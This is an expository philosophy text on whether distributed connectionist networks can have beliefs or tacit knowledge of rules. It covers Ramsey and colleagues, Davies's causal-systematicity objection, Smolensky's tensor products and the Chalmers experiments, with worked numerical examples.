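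One belief can also be active while another is idle. For example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used his belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both. According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense assumes that there is generally a fact about which beliefs he used.

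They built a small network to show what a mind without such facts would be like. Network A has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, connected by 68 weights. Each hidden and output unit also has a bias, a number added to its total input. They trained the network on sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten true and six false. Each proposition was a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified some new propositions correctly. The training propositions included one saying that dogs have legs but none about cats' legs, and the network accepted "Cats have legs". It rejected "Cats have scales", which was also new.

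In a semantic network, an older kind of model, each remembered proposition has its own labelled node, so a researcher can delete one proposition and leave the rest. In Network A, by contrast, each weight helps to store many propositions, and each answer depends on many weights. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer. The closest parallel to Clouseau's inference is the network's answer about cats' legs, which might rest on dogs having legs, or on cats sharing fur, paws and fleas with dogs. Nothing obvious in the weights distinguishes these possibilities.

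Network B had the same training plus one more truth, "Fish have eggs". The two sets of weights differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference represented the added fact. The comparison led to a further argument that indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur without sharing any useful feature that a connectionist could describe. In common-sense psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur form a genuine psychological group.

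### Must a belief have a place of its own?

Critics replied that the network might store its propositions separately in some hidden way. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, making it hard for an observer to locate, yet someone who understood the system could delete only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out a hidden code like this, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to the critics to show that one was likely. The four-weight network does have such a code, since nobody would notice the value of "forty" by looking at the weights one at a time. This example makes the possibility less far-fetched, but it is little evidence of what training tends to produce.

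Another proposal identified the belief that dogs have fur with the activation pattern of the four hidden units when that proposition is the input. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last longer than activation patterns. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it, and they hold thousands of other beliefs at the same time, but a network has only one activation pattern at any moment. They thought it no better to identify the belief with a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because they could not see how one disposition could be active in an inference like Clouseau's while another was not.

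Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, denied that when one representation is causally active, every other representation stored in the same units and connections must be active too. They offered a network as a counterexample. The natural reply is that whatever acts separately in their network is not truly distributed, so the dispute is partly about what "distributed" means.

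Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that distributed networks have no discrete part for each proposition. She denies that it follows that the representation of a proposition causes nothing. That would follow only if a representation had to be a discrete structure in order to have effects, and Ramsey and colleagues never argue for this. Her comparison is with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease, and they would not withdraw the claim if the complicated chemical structure that makes up the gene had no special significance in biochemistry. (It's an awkward example, because biochemists had traced the disease to a change in one amino acid in the 1950s, but the general point doesn't depend on it.)

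Egan also defends what she calls a minimalist view of folk psychology. People who explain each other's behaviour assume that beliefs are internal states with contents and effects, but they assume nothing about how the brain or any other machinery realises those states. As evidence, she cites research indicating that children have the concepts of belief, desire and intention by the age of six or seven, and there is no sign that they have any opinion about cognitive architecture. Folk psychology could still be refuted. If Martians controlled most apparent humans remotely, it would be false of those apparent humans, because their own beliefs would not be causing their behaviour.

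This seems right about what ordinary people assume, but the Clouseau example is still a problem. Egan grants that folk psychology is committed to something like propositional modularity. If Clouseau's belief about the hotel led him to his conclusion and his belief about the train did not, some difference in him must make this so. As Egan says, the difference could be complicated and have no name in connectionist theory, but it has to exist. *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft 1994), a later paper co-written by one of the original three, complicates the dispute further by arguing that the expression "folk psychology" is ambiguous in an important way, so anyone who says that folk psychology is false has to specify what they mean by it.

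### Separate beliefs and separate rules

Davies's 1989 argument resembles this one, since both concern whether a distributed network contains separate causes. But Ramsey and colleagues require a separate state for each proposition, while Davies requires a state for each rule that is shared by the many different responses it helps to produce. A network could meet either requirement and fail the other, as the two readers from the last section show. List has a separate item for each of 125 strings, so she could forget "bat" and nothing else, just as Henry forgot the keys, but she doesn't tacitly know the fifteen rules. Syst knows the rules but has no separate item for "bat" that she could lose.

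If Ramsey and colleagues are right, a mind made of such networks has no beliefs at all, whereas Davies's argument implies only that the network conforms to the rules without tacitly knowing them. Davies takes his standard from an account of tacit knowledge. Ordinary people have no view about tacit knowledge, so Egan's appeal to what they assume doesn't count against that standard.

Her appeal does count against a separate argument Davies published in 1991. Someone who has mastered the concept of a bachelor can infer from "Oscar is a bachelor" that Oscar is unmarried, and can make the same inference about Elmer. Davies held that, on our ordinary conception of a thinker, a single internal state must lie behind both inferences, so we would not be thinkers if our minds turned out to be distributed networks with no such state. Egan agrees that both inferences show mastery of one concept, but denies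 that common sense requires a single computational state to carry them out.

Another difference is that beliefs have to last, which is why Ramsey and colleagues rejected activation patterns, whereas a causal common factor need only be at work whenever the relevant transition takes place. A pattern that appeared on the hidden units each time a word began with "b", and then vanished, could be part of such a factor. Davies's stronger argument therefore concerns the network's activity as well as its weights. It depends on whether the patterns have syntactic structure, a physical property that is systematically tied to what they mean and also determines what they do.

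## How does Davies's structural objection work?

Davies's objection is that a typical network represents the same thing with different activation patterns in different contexts, so the responses that fall under one rule have no exact common cause. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a system tacitly knows a rule, one causal common factor helps to produce every input-output transition that the rule covers.
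2. Different inputs can reliably engage the same common factor only if their representations share a syntactic property, one tied to both meaning and effects.
3. In a typical network with distributed representations, a concept has no constant activation pattern. Its pattern varies with the context, so the inputs that involve the concept do not share the required property.
4. The transitions that the rule covers therefore draw on overlapping weights in varying proportions, and no single mechanism is responsible for all of them.
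5. So the network does not, strictly speaking, tacitly know the rule, even if its behaviour fits the rule perfectly.

The opening claim is just Davies's account of tacit knowledge applied to a single rule. Connectionists who accept that account can still dispute that a common cause requires a shared property, or that ordinary networks lack such a property.

### Three constraints

A year after the original paper, Davies (1990) gave a longer version of the argument in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks*. As Budding (2025) explains it in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, a system must meet three constraints to count as having tacit knowledge. She illustrates them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. It completes "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" with "Paris" and "The Brandenburg Gate is located in" with "Berlin".

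The constraint of semantic description requires the system's input and output states to represent or register something. Budding notes that Davies does not say in detail what this takes. The constraint is easy to meet in her example, because the inputs and outputs are ordinary words. Its purpose is to let us group transitions by meaning. For example, several differently worded prompts are all about the location of the Eiffel Tower, so we can group the transitions from them and look for a common cause.

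Davies's requirement of causal systematicity is that, when transitions share a common pattern, some mechanism "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". To meet this requirement, Budding's network would need one process underlying all its answers about the Eiffel Tower and a different one underlying all its answers about the Brandenburg Gate.

A process is systematic only relative to a particular pattern. Suppose a network has one mechanism for the Eiffel Tower and another for the Sacré-Coeur, which is also in Paris. The network is systematic relative to the pattern of being about the Eiffel Tower, but not relative to the pattern of being about something in Paris. We can't say whether a network is causally systematic until we have a theory whose axioms pick out the relevant patterns, as the fifteen letter-sound rules pick out fifteen patterns.

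Budding follows Davies in requiring only the inputs and outputs to have meanings, though she thinks it would be worth finding out whether the common factors between them do too. A defender of networks therefore only has to show that one mechanism produces the answers to all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower, and does not have to find an internal state that means "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

The remaining constraint, syntactic structure, connects the other two. It requires inputs with related meanings to share some property that engages the right mechanism. In the example, one unit or activation pattern might be present at the input whenever the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. A new prompt containing that pattern would then engage the same mechanism as the old ones. According to Budding, Davies thinks this is the constraint distributed networks fail, and without syntactic structure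 they can't have causal systematicity either.

### Why a common cause needs a common property

No mechanism can respond directly to what something means. A vending machine accepts a coin because of its size, weight and metal, so the coin's value matters only if those properties reliably indicate it. Similarly, a mechanism in the head or in a network can treat all representations of 40 alike only if something physical about them triggers it.

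Davies takes his notion of syntax from Fodor, who puts three conditions on a syntactic property of a representation:

- It is a physical property, though it may be an abstract one such as a shape, which ink and chalk marks can share.
- It is systematically related to what the representation means.
- It helps determine what the representation causes.

Fodor's comparison is with a key, whose shape determines which locks it will open.

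Suppose a machine scans printed cards bearing numerals and prints their values. The shape of the word "forty" meets all three conditions because it is physical, it goes with the value 40, and the scanner reacts to it. The shape therefore connects the card's meaning to the machine's behaviour. Three other properties each fail one condition. The fact that the word stands for 40 is not a physical property of the card. A crease is physical and may well affect the scanner, but it has nothing to do with the number. If the printer used green ink for every card containing "forty", the colour would be physical and tied to the meaning, but it would not affect a scanner that sees only black and white.

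Suppose the machine reads three-letter strings aloud, and 25 of its cards are for strings that begin with "b". If all 25 cards start with the same shape, one detector for that shape can operate the component that makes the "b" sound. If someone replaces the cards with 25 unrelated squiggles, the machine needs 25 detectors. These could all operate the same sound component, so the output would still have a common cause. But the machine would recognize each squiggle separately, and a new card for a string beginning with "b" would do nothing until an engineer added another detector.

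So a common cause late in a process requires a shared property in the inputs to that stage, but not in the original inputs. Once any of the 25 detectors has fired, the machine is in a state that all 25 cards can produce, and this state is a shared property for every later stage. A connectionist could therefore claim that a network constructs the missing property in its hidden layers.

Someone could also object that the 25 squiggles do share a property, that of being one of those 25 squiggles. If this counted as syntactic, any collection of inputs would meet the requirement. Fodor's condition about effects excludes it, because each detector reacts to the particular lines on one card and none reacts to membership of the set. But it is not easy to say in general which properties are too artificial to count, and Davies's objection depends on being able to do so.

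Fodor and Pylyshyn made a related complaint about connectionism in 1988. They claimed that only classical architectures, which process structured symbols as conventional computers do, are committed to a language of thought. A language of thought, in their sense, consists of mental representations whose meaning depends on their parts and how the parts are arranged. Davies cites them to support the step from common causes to shared properties, but his argument has a different starting point. One of their arguments appeals to the "systematicity" of thought, meaning that someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Davies's causal systematicity concerns what produces a system's responses, so a machine that reads 125 strings aloud could have it without being able to think anything. Rejecting Fodor and Pylyshyn's claims about human thought therefore does not refute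 Davies's argument, which depends only on his account of tacit knowledge.

### A network that meets the requirement

A connectionist network can satisfy all three constraints. A network for the same 125 three-letter strings could have fifteen input units, one for each letter in each position, and fifteen output units, one for each sound in each position. Of the 225 possible connections between them, fifteen have a weight of 1, so that each letter unit drives the unit for its own sound, and the other 210 have a weight of zero.

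When the network is given "bat", three input units become active, and three weights carry that activity to three output units. The weight from the unit for an initial "b" does the same job in "bad" and in every other string that begins with "b". If we delete that weight, the network's output changes for exactly 25 strings, the same ones that Syst loses when she forgets the rule for an initial "b". For instance, "bat" comes out as "at".

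The fifteen weights embody the fifteen rules. The activity of the "b" unit is also a syntactic property in Fodor's sense, because it is physical, correlates with the letter "b", and determines which sound follows. So Davies's objection can't simply be that networks consist of units and weights.

This network uses local representation and gives up shared storage, so few connectionists would be content with it. But distributed representation alone doesn't cause a failure either. Ordinary computers store each character as a string of binary digits. In ASCII, "b" is 01100010 and "d" is 01100100. The two codes match in six of their eight places, and every digit helps represent many characters, so the representation is distributed. Yet "b" has the same code in "bat", "bed" and every other word, and programs can respond to that code wherever it appears.

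The four-weight network from the last section also had this feature. Its pattern for "forty" never varied, so the sum of the four weights could serve as a rule for that word. To show that a network lacks such rules, Davies also needs the claim that the pattern for a single thing varies.

### Coffee in a cup and coffee in a can

In 1988, Smolensky, in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, supplied a reason to expect this variation. His example begins with a network that represents a cup of coffee by the features a cup of coffee has. To find the part of the pattern that represents the coffee, we subtract the pattern for an empty cup. A simplified version looks like this:

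| Feature | Cup with coffee | Empty cup | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright container | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Curved porcelain surface | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Finger-sized handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Burnt smell | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column represents coffee, but only coffee as it occurs in a cup. If we start with a can of ground coffee and subtract an empty can, the burnt smell remains, but we have brown granules packed into a cylinder instead of hot liquid. If we start with a coffee tree and subtract a tree without coffee, we are left with something like clusters of berries, without even the burnt smell. Smolensky says that the various coffee patterns have a "family resemblance", meaning that they overlap in various ways but no feature has to be common to all of them.

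Behind the example is what Smolensky calls the dimension shift. When we describe what a network does, we use concepts such as coffee and cup. Its units encode finer features, such as being hot or touching porcelain. Everything the network does depends on those features, and a concept like coffee corresponds to a loose and shifting group of them. In a sentence, the word "coffee" stays the same and the context is in the words around it. In Smolensky's kind of network, some of the context gets into the pattern for coffee itself. (Porcelain, after all, has nothing to do with coffee in general.)

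Smolensky offered this description to explain how networks can represent complex things in terms of simpler ones, not to object to them. He thought that similar patterns for coffee would have similar effects. Davies accepts the description but concludes that if the patterns for coffee only resemble one another, no constant pattern is available to engage a single mechanism whenever coffee is involved. Budding makes the same point with language, where the representation of "coffee" in "drinking coffee" is likely to differ from its representation in "a cup of coffee".

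Context can also make a difference in a network whose inputs are constant. In the large numeral network described earlier, the same five input units represent "forty" in all nine numerals that contain it, and the same 100 weights carry the same signal from those units to the twenty hidden units. But each hidden unit adds this signal to the one from the other word before converting the total into its own activity, and the conversion compresses large totals much more than small ones.

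Suppose that "forty" contributes 1 to a hidden unit's total, "fifty" contributes −1, "three" contributes nothing and "seven" contributes 3. With "three", replacing "fifty" by "forty" raises the total from −1 to 1 and the unit's activity by 0.46, from about 0.27 to 0.73. With "seven", the same replacement raises the total from 2 to 4, but the activity by only 0.10, from about 0.88 to 0.98. So even when the input has syntactic structure, a shared word need not have the same effect later in the network. Whether these differences matter depends on how they affect the output units, which we can't know without the trained weights.

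### Two patterns for one predicate

Evans's small language can illustrate what happens to a rule when a predicate's pattern varies between sentences. In that language, one axiom for "F" is used to derive the meanings of both "Fa" (John is bald) and "Fb" (Harry is bald). Suppose a network represents predicates over three units, and "F" produces the pattern (1.0, 0.2, 0.1) in "Fa" and (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) in "Fb".

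These patterns are very similar. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for patterns that point in exactly the same direction and 0 for patterns at right angles. To calculate it, we multiply the matching entries and add the results:

(1.0 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.95

We then divide by the product of the patterns' lengths, √1.05 × √0.91, or about 0.977, which gives a cosine of about 0.97. But none of the three units has the same activity in both sentences.

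We can now add an output unit whose activity means that the named person is bald. It receives signals over connections with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8, and it switches on if the weighted signals add up to more than 0.6.

| | "Fa" | "Fb" |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern for "F" | 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 |
| Signals over the three connections | 0.60, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.54, 0.02, 0.24 |
| Total | 0.72 | 0.80 |
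| Total without the third connection | 0.64 | 0.56 |

The network gets both sentences right, but the third connection supplies about a ninth of the total for "Fa" and nearly a third of the total for "Fb". If we delete that connection, the network still responds that John is bald but no longer responds that Harry is. Nothing in the axiom for "F" corresponds to this difference, because the axiom makes the same contribution to both sentences.

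The three weights together are not the common factor Davies requires, although a connectionist might propose them because both responses use all three. The network also uses those weights for "G", "H" and every other predicate, which are further patterns over the same three units. A cause that helps to produce all 100 responses is no more specific to baldness than the speaker's hearing is. To find something specific to "F", we would have to consider how the network uses the weights when "F" occurs, and it uses them differently in "Fa" and "Fb". The core of the objection is that neither the weights as a whole nor any particular way of using them is both common to all the sentences with "F" and specific to them. The four-weight network avoided this problem because the constant pattern for "forty" always used the weights in the same way.

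However, the two patterns for "F" do share a property, since the entries in each add up to 1.3. This sum is a physical property in the abstract sense that Fodor allows, and any two patterns will share countless properties like it. It is not a syntactic property here, because the output unit weights the three signals unequally, giving totals of 0.72 and 0.80. But suppose that the pattern for "F" added up to 1.3 in all ten of its sentences, that no other predicate's pattern did, and that later units responded only to the sum. The sum would then meet all three of Fodor's conditions, even if no two of the ten patterns were the same.

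Davies therefore needs the claim that there is no suitable constant property, which is stronger than the claim that there is no constant pattern. Smolensky's example clearly supports the weaker claim. It also makes the stronger one plausible, since the coffee patterns differ so much that it is hard to think of a property they all share. But it doesn't prove the stronger claim, because the later units might respond to a shared property that no observer would notice.

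### How strong is the conclusion?

In the 1989 paper, Davies says that describing a network as tacitly knowing a set of rules is "at best, approximately correct". Changing one number in the four-weight network, whose weights were 25, 20, −3.5 and −1.5, shows what approximate correctness could amount to. Suppose that "forty" is still 1, 1, 1, 1 before "three" but becomes 1, 1, 1, 0.8 before "seven". "Forty" then adds 40 to the total in "forty-three" and 40.3 in "forty-seven". If the network rounds its answers to whole numbers, it still gives 43 and 47.

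A psychologist who said that this network has a rule giving "forty" the value 40 would be nearly right, and would predict both answers correctly. The error appears when we try to revise the rule. If we raise every weight by 5, as before, "forty" adds 60 before "three" but only 59.3 before "seven", so the rounded answers are 63 and 66. The change revises the rule exactly in one numeral but only roughly in the other, and no single quantity in the network is its value for "forty".

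An approximation of this kind may still be good enough, since most scientific descriptions are approximate. Some connectionists already regarded the rules as an idealisation of what the network does, a position the philosopher Andy Clark calls "Newtonian" in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990). Davies objects to the strict claim that one cause lies behind all the transitions a rule covers.

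The objection is also limited to typical networks. The one-unit-per-letter network is an exception, and so is any distributed network that has constant patterns and uses them in a constant way. Budding, too, presents it as an objection about the more complex connectionist networks. A single network with a common cause for each rule would not refute Davies, but if researchers kept finding such networks, it would become harder to say what is typical.

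If people's mental processes are strictly systematic in Davies's sense, networks that are only approximately systematic are the wrong models of those processes. Someone convinced that the mind is a distributed network could instead conclude that people do not strictly have tacit knowledge of grammar or of letter-sound rules. Davies's argument gives no reason to prefer either conclusion, so the choice depends on evidence about people, such as the patterns of loss and revision that Evans and Davies discussed.

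The objection is probably weakest in its claim about "typical" networks. Davies's 1989 paper gives general reasons why a network could behave correctly without a common cause for each rule, and those reasons seem sound. But the paper contains no analysis of a trained network, and showing that ordinary networks lack such causes requires examining what training produces. The standard training procedure neither requires nor forbids a constant internal pattern for each concept. A network with few hidden units might do better by using one mechanism for many inputs than by handling each input separately, in which case training would tend to produce something close to common causes.

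Success on new sentences does not show that a network has a single mechanism for "F". Suppose a network trained on eight of the sentences with "F" also handles the other two correctly. It may have such a mechanism. But if the patterns for "F" in the new sentences have a cosine of 0.97 with those in the old ones, they will probably have much the same effects, and the output unit may well end up on the right side of its threshold even without one. A network can generalize through similarity without any exact common cause, so two networks with the same record on new sentences could differ in whether they have a common cause, which is what matters to Davies.

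## Can distributed representations supply the missing structure?

A connectionist can reply that Davies's constant property may exist without being visible in any single unit. Every unit's activity might change from sentence to sentence while something about the whole pattern stays the same. Smolensky (1990) gives the best-known method for constructing such patterns in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. He says the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack on connectionism.

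### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky treats a structured thing, such as a sentence, as a set of roles, each with a filler. A sentence of Evans's language has two roles, predicate and name, and in "Fa" the fillers are "F" and "a". Each filler and role has its own pattern of numbers. We put a filler in a role by multiplying each number in the filler's pattern by each number in the role's. The result is a tensor product, a grid with one unit for each pair of numbers. We represent the whole sentence by adding the grids together.

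Suppose that "F" is (1, 2), the predicate role is (0.6, 0.8), "a" is (3, 1) and the name role is (−0.8, 0.6).

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| "F" in the predicate role | 0.6, 0.8 | 1.2, 1.6 |
| "a" in the name role | −2.4, 1.8 | −0.8, 0.6 |
| Sum, which represents "Fa" | −1.8, 2.6 | 0.4, 2.2 |

None of the four units stands for "F", since each has a contribution from both words. But we can get "F" back by multiplying each row of the sum by the predicate role:

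- Top row: (−1.8 × 0.6) + (2.6 × 0.8) = 1
- Bottom row: (0.4 × 0.6) + (2.2 × 0.8) = 2

This is (1, 2), the exact pattern for "F". Multiplying by the name role in the same way returns (3, 1), the pattern for "a".

The roles also show which word does what. Adding the two fillers gives (4, 3) whichever one is the predicate. But if "F" and "a" swap roles, the tensor product changes to a grid with rows (1, 3) and (−1, 2). In the same way, a network could represent "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" differently.

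The recovery is this easy because the two role patterns are at right angles, so multiplying by one of them cancels everything in the other role. Smolensky proves that exact recovery is possible as long as no role pattern is a weighted sum of the others, which is a weaker condition. Suppose the name role were (0.8, 0.6) instead. Multiplying by the predicate role would then return (3.88, 2.96), which is "F" with a lot of "a" mixed in, but multiplying by roughly (−2.14, 2.86) would still return (1, 2). To meet Smolensky's condition, a network needs at least as many role units as roles. With more roles than units, the fillers start to mix with one another.

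### Does the network use the structure?

If "b" is (−1, 2), the grid for "Fb" has rows (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.4, 2.8), so all four units have different activity than in "Fa". But "F" adds the same four numbers to both grids, and it would add them to the grid for a sentence with any other name.

It doesn't follow that the network has a rule for "F". We recovered the pattern with arithmetic, but Davies requires a cause inside the system. So we need to add something that responds to the grid, such as an output unit that means "the named person is bald", with weights of 0.12, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32 on its connections from the four units.

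| | Signals over the four connections | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "Fa" | −0.216, 0.416, 0.096, 0.704 | 1 |
| "Fb" | 0.168, 0.032, −0.096, 0.896 | 1 |

The individual signals differ, but they add up to exactly 1 in both sentences. They would do so for every name, because whatever a name adds to one signal it takes away from another. If a second predicate "G" has the pattern (2, −1), every sentence with "G" gives a total of 0. (For ten predicates to be this easy to separate, their patterns would need ten numbers each.)

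The total meets all three of Fodor's conditions for a syntactic property. It is a physical magnitude, it correlates with the meaning of "F", and it determines what the output unit does. A network built like this therefore has what Davies says a typical network lacks, even though every unit's activity varies with the context.

The example also shows that deleting a single connection can mislead us when we test for a common cause. If we delete the second connection, the total falls to 0.58 for "Fa" but only to 0.97 for "Fb". The last section used uneven damage like this to illustrate a network with no common cause, but this network has one. To find it, we have to intervene on the right combination of units. Subtracting the four numbers that "F" contributes lowers both totals to 0.

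Smolensky makes a more general observation that supports this reply. If every unit's activity is just a weighted sum of its inputs, networks with local and distributed representations behave in exactly corresponding ways, with some qualifications. Take the reading network with one unit for each letter, which meets Davies's requirement. We could give each letter a pattern over all fifteen input units, with the patterns at right angles to one another, and adjust the weights to match. The network would pronounce every string as before. It would be odd to say that the common cause for the initial "b" had disappeared when we had only spread it over more units. However, Smolensky notes that the two versions would react differently to local damage and learn differently. The correspondence also fails for nonlinear units, which include the hidden units of most trained networks.

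Tensor products also don't always add the same numbers for the same word, because roles don't have to be fixed positions. Smolensky shows that a well-known model of the English past tense, by David Rumelhart and James McClelland, fits his scheme if each speech sound's role is defined by its two neighbours. "F" then has a different role before "a" than before "b", and contributes different numbers. This brings back the variation that Davies needs, unless the role patterns share something that later units respond to.

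### Are the parts really there?

The strongest resistance to tensor products came from philosophers who doubted that the products' parts are real. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, had explained the systematicity of thought by claiming that related thoughts have the same parts, and that mental processes operate on those parts. This seemed to force connectionists either to leave systematicity unexplained or to build networks with such parts and concede that the networks merely implement a classical symbol system, but Smolensky hoped to avoid both.

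Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, replied that Smolensky had not succeeded. When someone writes the classical symbol "Fa", an "F" occurs on the page. When a network has the activities −1.8, 2.6, 0.4 and 2.2, the patterns (1, 2) and (3, 1) don't occur in it. Fodor and McLaughlin call these patterns "imaginary" and argue that they can't cause anything because they don't occur. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, a defence of the classical view, illustrates the contrast with an inference from "if there's smoke, there's fire" to "if there's no fire, there's no smoke". A classical process rearranges the representations of smoke and fire. In a connectionist process, a pattern such as (1, 2, 3, 4) causes another such as (5, 6, 7, 8), and no part of the first pattern represents smoke.

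Another reason for doubt is that countless pairs of grids add up to the grid for "Fa", and its four numbers give no reason to prefer the pair we started with. Phillips, in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, notes that a vector in general has no unique decomposition into the parts it is supposed to represent. This seems right if we look only at the grid, but the weights that lead out of it do give a reason to prefer some ways of dividing it, because the output unit for baldness responds to what "F" contributes and not to what the name contributes.

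Davies can't simply borrow this objection. Fodor and McLaughlin require a part that occurs on its own account, whereas Davies requires a property, and a whole pattern can have a property without having a part that corresponds to it. A vending machine can respond to a coin's weight, though no piece of the coin is its weight. Similarly, the total of 1 belongs to the whole grid for "Fa". Even if Fodor and McLaughlin are right that "F" is not a constituent of that grid, the network could still have a common cause for everything it does with "F".

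Their second objection was that systematic thought is a law of nature, and that connectionism permits it without explaining why it must occur. They allowed that Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent "aRb" if and only if it can represent "bRa", but he could equally well wire one so that the ability to represent "aRb" goes with the ability to represent the last of the Mohicans. Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, answered that a human brain would also lose its systematic abilities if someone rewired it, and nobody takes this to show that human thought is systematic only by luck. The computer scientist Robert Hadley also argues that the appeal to necessity is untenable.

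The answer seems good enough for Davies's question, which is about the causes in a particular network as it is now. Other ways of wiring the network matter only to his claim about typical networks, and to assess that claim we need to know which wirings training tends to produce. Chalmers similarly says that a complete connectionist psychology must identify the property that makes a network systematic and explain how development leads to it.

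### Parts that can be recovered

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that a representation can have structure without containing its parts. He called the classical arrangement, in which the parts occur in the whole, concatenative compositionality. The alternative, functional compositionality, requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back. Tensor products meet this requirement because multiplication can be used both to build the whole and to recover the parts.

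Number codes like those of the logician Kurt Gödel also qualify, and they are a good test case for Davies. In a simple version, "F" has the number 3, "a" has 5 and "b" has 2. The code for a sentence is 2 raised to the predicate's number, multiplied by 3 raised to the name's number. "Fa" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944, and "Fb" becomes 2³ × 3² = 72. Neither number contains an "F", but anyone can recover it by counting how many times the number divides evenly by 2, which in both cases is three, the number for "F".

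Two machines could receive these codes and report whether the named person is bald. The first has a table with an entry for each of the 100 codes. The second works in binary, where 1,944 is 11110011000 and 72 is 1001000. A code ends in 1000 exactly when its sentence contains "F", so the second machine checks only the last four digits. The two machines use identical codes, with exactly the same functional compositionality, but only the second has a common cause for its ten responses about baldness, because the first makes no use of the shared ending.

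So functional compositionality is too weak for Davies's purposes. It guarantees that some procedure could recover "F", but he requires that the system's own responses depend on it. It does answer the claim that a common cause is possible only if the parts occur in the whole, because the second machine has the common cause without such parts.

### Turning active sentences into passive ones

Chalmers wanted to show that networks can use this kind of structure without first extracting the parts. He conceded that if a network had to decode a sentence into words before doing anything with it, it would be processing symbols in the classical way, and the distributed patterns would only implement that processing.

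Chalmers used sentences like "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John". With five words to choose from in each of three slots, there were 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones. He used two networks. The first was an encoder of Jordan Pollack's design, with 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. It received three words, each a pattern over 13 units, and learned to reproduce them. Everything passed through the 13 hidden units, so their pattern became a compressed code for the three words. For a passive sentence, the encoder first compressed phrases such as "is loved" and then used the results as inputs. Chalmers trained it on all 250 sentences until it could decode every one.

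The second network had 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units. Its task was to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for the corresponding passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the 50 active sentences left over. In all 50 cases, the output decoded to the correct passive sentence. The reverse transformation, from passive to active, also scored 100 per cent. (Someone who guessed among the 125 passives would be right less than once in a hundred tries.)

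This is good evidence against the view that only a representation with explicit parts can support such operations. Chalmers also inferred that the network can't be working like a look-up table, because a table would have no entries for the 50 new sentences.

There are reasons to discount the scores. Chalmers trained the encoder on all 250 sentences, including every test sentence. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* reports that he noted only limited generalisation when the encoder was trained on a sample. The paper attributes this to the patterns he chose for the words, and reports 100 per cent generalisation with different ones. Phillips points out that words of the same class, such as verbs, shared a feature in Chalmers's patterns. Chalmers had therefore built in some of the similarity that helped the network.

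Another complaint is that the test was too easy. Hadley proposed that a network is strongly systematic only if it can handle words in positions where they never appeared in training. He judged that Chalmers's network fell short of this standard, since every word had probably appeared in all its positions during training. Phillips explains that a layered network with a separate unit for each word in each position can't meet the standard, because if "Mary" is never the object in training, the weights for "Mary" as object don't acquire useful values. He had more success with a recurrent network, which processes the words of a pair one at a time through the same weights. Its task was to repeat pairs containing an item that had never appeared in second place during training. After 200 training pairs it did so perfectly. After 50, its average score was 76 per cent by a lenient measure and 36 per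 cent by a strict one.

But a network can fail Hadley's standard and still meet Davies's. Davies's rules for reading aloud concern letters in particular positions. A network with one mechanism for an initial "b" and a separate one for a final "b" would tacitly know those rules, even if it could do nothing with a letter in a new position. It would lack tacit knowledge only of a theory with a single rule for "b" in every position.

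John is the subject of 25 of the active sentences used with Chalmers's network, and their passives all end in "by John". On Davies's account, the network tacitly knows a rule for this only if one state or mechanism helps to produce all 25 endings. The network's scores don't show whether one does, since a network can also generalise through similarity. A better test would be to look for a property that the 25 codes share, change it to the one that goes with Michael as subject, and see whether all 25 passives now end in "by Michael".

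Chalmers says distributed networks can represent structure mainly because they have "no context-free configuration that always and only represents a given concept". He thinks a concept that can take different forms can enter into different combinations. This account is awkward to use against Davies, who takes almost the same claim as a premise for denying that networks tacitly know rules. They can both be right only if the lack of a constant configuration does not settle whether there is a constant property.

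### If the network only implements rules

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied differently to Fodor and Pylyshyn. They pointed out that connectionists had made many attempts to represent structure, so the two sides could hardly be disagreeing about that. They also accepted that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but denied that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. For instance, one way to add two numbers is to move 1 at a time from the second to the first until the second reaches zero. Most people can add a million to a million in less than a second, but neurons are too slow to carry out a million steps in that time. The hardware therefore helps to determine which procedures the mind could be using.

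Fodor and Pylyshyn count a network that implements a classical system as a victory for the classical side, whereas Davies would simply say that the network has tacit knowledge. It doesn't matter to him whether we call the network classical, so the charge of "mere implementation" is not an objection in this dispute. Connectionists who want to credit networks with tacit knowledge could even welcome the charge.

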